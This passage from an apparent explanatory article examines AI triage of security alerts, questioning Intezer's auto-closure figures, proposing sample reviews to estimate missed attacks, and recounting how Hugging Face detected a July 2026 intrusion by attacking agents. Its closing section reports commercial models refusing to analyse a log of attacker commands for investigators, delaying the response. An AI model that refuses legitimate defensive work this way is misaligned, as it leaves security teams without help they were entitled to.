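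### What Intezer's closure rate leaves out

Production systems already close most alerts without involving a person. Fishbein reports that Intezer's system automatically closed 81.7 percent of about 73,000 AI-related alerts, escalated 5.4 percent to an analyst, and marked the remaining 12.9 percent for follow-up.

The system had labeled only 79.8 percent of the alerts "benign", so it must have closed at least 1.9 percent, or about 1,400 alerts, that it had labeled suspicious or malicious. There may be good reasons for this, such as an attack that other software had already blocked, but the published figures don't show them.

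Intezer's percentages measure how much work the system saved, but not how many of the closed alerts were real attacks or unsafe behavior. Fishbein separately classified 5.8 percent of the same alerts as security risks, but didn't publish how the system had handled them. The totals are consistent with the system closing all of those alerts or none of them. Canale's simulation can measure how many attacks are wrongly closed because every attack in it has a label.

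A company can estimate how many of its closed alerts were attacks by having people review a random sample. Intezer's system closed about 59,600 alerts. If reviewers checked 300 of them and found no attacks, the attack rate among closed alerts would probably be below 1 percent, which could still mean nearly 600 missed attacks. Checking 3,000 and finding none would lower that limit to about 60, but the review would take 250 hours at five minutes per alert.

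Sampling finds common problems better than rare ones. If 2 percent of the closed alerts involved unsafe agent behavior, a sample of 300 would contain about six examples. For rare attacks, the company can also replay known ones and check whether the system leaves at least one alert open for each.

### How Hugging Face noticed the July intrusion

AI triage can also reveal real intrusions, as Hugging Face says it did in the July 2026 break-in. A language model sorted the company's security telemetry to separate real signals from everyday noise, and the combination of several signals exposed the attackers. Fusion also relies on combining signals.

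Hugging Face still detected the intrusion late. It wrote on Thursday 16 July that it had done so "earlier this week", which probably means Monday 13 July at the earliest. The agents had been spreading through its clusters since Saturday. By the end of Sunday, they had carried out 91 percent of the actions that the company later recovered from Saturday to Monday.

Hugging Face doesn't state why the response lagged, but it has since changed its alerting so that a severe signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. That suggests that weekend alerts had not reached people quickly enough. Lee's explanation is that each signal looked too minor to escalate, which would be a failure at an earlier step. Both explanations could be true, but faster paging helps only if the system has already combined the weak signals into a severe one.

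Hugging Face then wanted AI agents to analyze the log of more than 17,000 attacker actions, but the commercial models it tried first refused, which delayed the investigation again. Their safety filters couldn't distinguish an investigator submitting attack commands from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own machines, and finished in hours what it estimates would normally take days. It advises other companies to choose and test such a model before they need one. Running the model locally also keeps stolen credentials from leaving their systems during an investigation.
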